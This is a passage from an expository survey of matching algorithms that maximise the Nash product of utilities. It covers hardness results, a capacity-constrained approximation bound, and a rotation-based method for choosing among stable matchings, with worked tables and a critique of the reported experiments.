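The problem becomes harder when firms can hire several workers, because the logarithm of a firm's utility is then no longer a sum over its workers. Jain and Vaish (2023), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences*, proved that finding a matching that maximizes the product of utilities is NP-hard even if each firm can hire only two workers, all values are 0, 1 or 2, and nobody assigns a positive value to more than three others. They also gave approximation algorithms.

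*Approximating One-Sided and Two-Sided Nash Social Welfare With Capacities* (Gokhale, Sagar and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for finding an assignment whose geometric mean of utilities is always within a factor of 1.33 of the maximum. It assumes that a firm never values two groups of workers together at more than the sum of their separate values. The algorithm treats one of each firm's positions as the main one and the rest as secondary. It counts every worker's own utility, but only the worker in the main position counts towards the firm's utility. Under this simplification, the sum of the logarithms of the utilities splits into one term per worker, so a standard network-flow method can find the best assignment.

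The simplification ignores everyone a firm hires except the worker in its main position. A firm with k workers values them at no more than k times its favourite, so it undercounts the firm's utility by at most a factor of k. With m workers and n firms, the product of these factors is at most (m/n)^n. The geometric mean is over all m + n participants, so the loss is at most a factor of (m/n)^(n/(m + n)):

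| Workers per firm | Largest possible loss factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 |
| 3.6 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.05 |

The factor falls in the last two rows because firms make up a smaller fraction of the participants, even though each firm could be losing more. With 100 workers per firm, the guarantee would still hold if an average firm got only 1% of its best utility. Gokhale and colleagues suggest studying an objective that gives the two sides equal weight regardless of their numbers. For that objective, the same argument would show only that the loss is at most a factor of √(m/n), which is 10 with 100 workers per firm.

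Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.0000759, even if firms have no hiring limits. This leaves a wide gap between that bound and 1.33. If the number of firms is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the maximum as the organiser wants.

### The largest product among stable matchings

The matching with the largest Nash product need not be stable, so a worker and a firm may prefer each other to their assigned partners. Rasheed, Ghalme and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Stable Matching*, propose maximising the product among stable matchings only. They use the traditional version of the problem, in which n men and n women rank each other. Each person's first choice is worth n to them, their second n − 1, and so on down to 1.

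Their algorithm starts from the stable matching that is best for every man. It then considers "rotations", in which several men exchange partners in a cycle. Each man gets a partner he likes less, and each woman gets one she likes more. Every stable matching results from some set of rotations, although some rotations can happen only after others. Each rotation changes the sum of the logarithms by a fixed amount, regardless of which others have been applied, so a network-flow method can find the best permitted set in O(n⁴ log n) steps.

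One of their examples has five men and five women. Its three rotations are all simple swaps: men 1 and 4, men 2 and 5, and then men 3 and 5, who can swap only after men 2 and 5 have. This gives six stable matchings. In the table, a first choice has rank 0, so lower totals are better:

| Swaps | Men's total rank | Women's total rank | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 | 45,000 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 11 | 60,000 |
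| 2 and 5 | 4 | 12 | 72,000 |
| 2 and 5, 3 and 5 | 7 | 9 | 72,000 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 5 | 6 | 9 | 96,000 |
| All three | 9 | 6 | 96,000 |

Rasheed and colleagues compare the matching in the fifth row with the one in the second, which an existing rule selects for having the smallest sum of ranks. Both matchings have a sum of 15, but the gap between men and women is 7 in the second and 3 in the fifth. Because the sums are equal, the example shows the product breaking a tie rather than finding a better compromise. The product itself also ties between a matching that favours the men and one that favours the women. Lotteries would prevent such a tie by making the feasible set convex.

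They also tested the rule on random markets of 25 men and 25 women, with 100,000 markets for each of four ways of generating preferences. They compared it with rules that minimise the sum of ranks, the worst rank or the gap between the sexes. For each pair of fairness measures, no other rule did better than the product rule on both. On a chart combining all the measures, where a smaller area means a fairer result, the product rule's area was at least 93.5% smaller than any other rule's. But the chart scales each measure by the difference between the best and worst of the four rules, so a large difference in area can come from a small difference in ranks.

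The results also depend on setting the utility of a last choice at 1. With 25 people on each side, moving someone from their last choice to their second-last doubles their utility, while moving them from their second choice to their first raises it by only 4%. The rule therefore gives high priority to people near the bottom of their lists, even if they see little difference between their last two choices.
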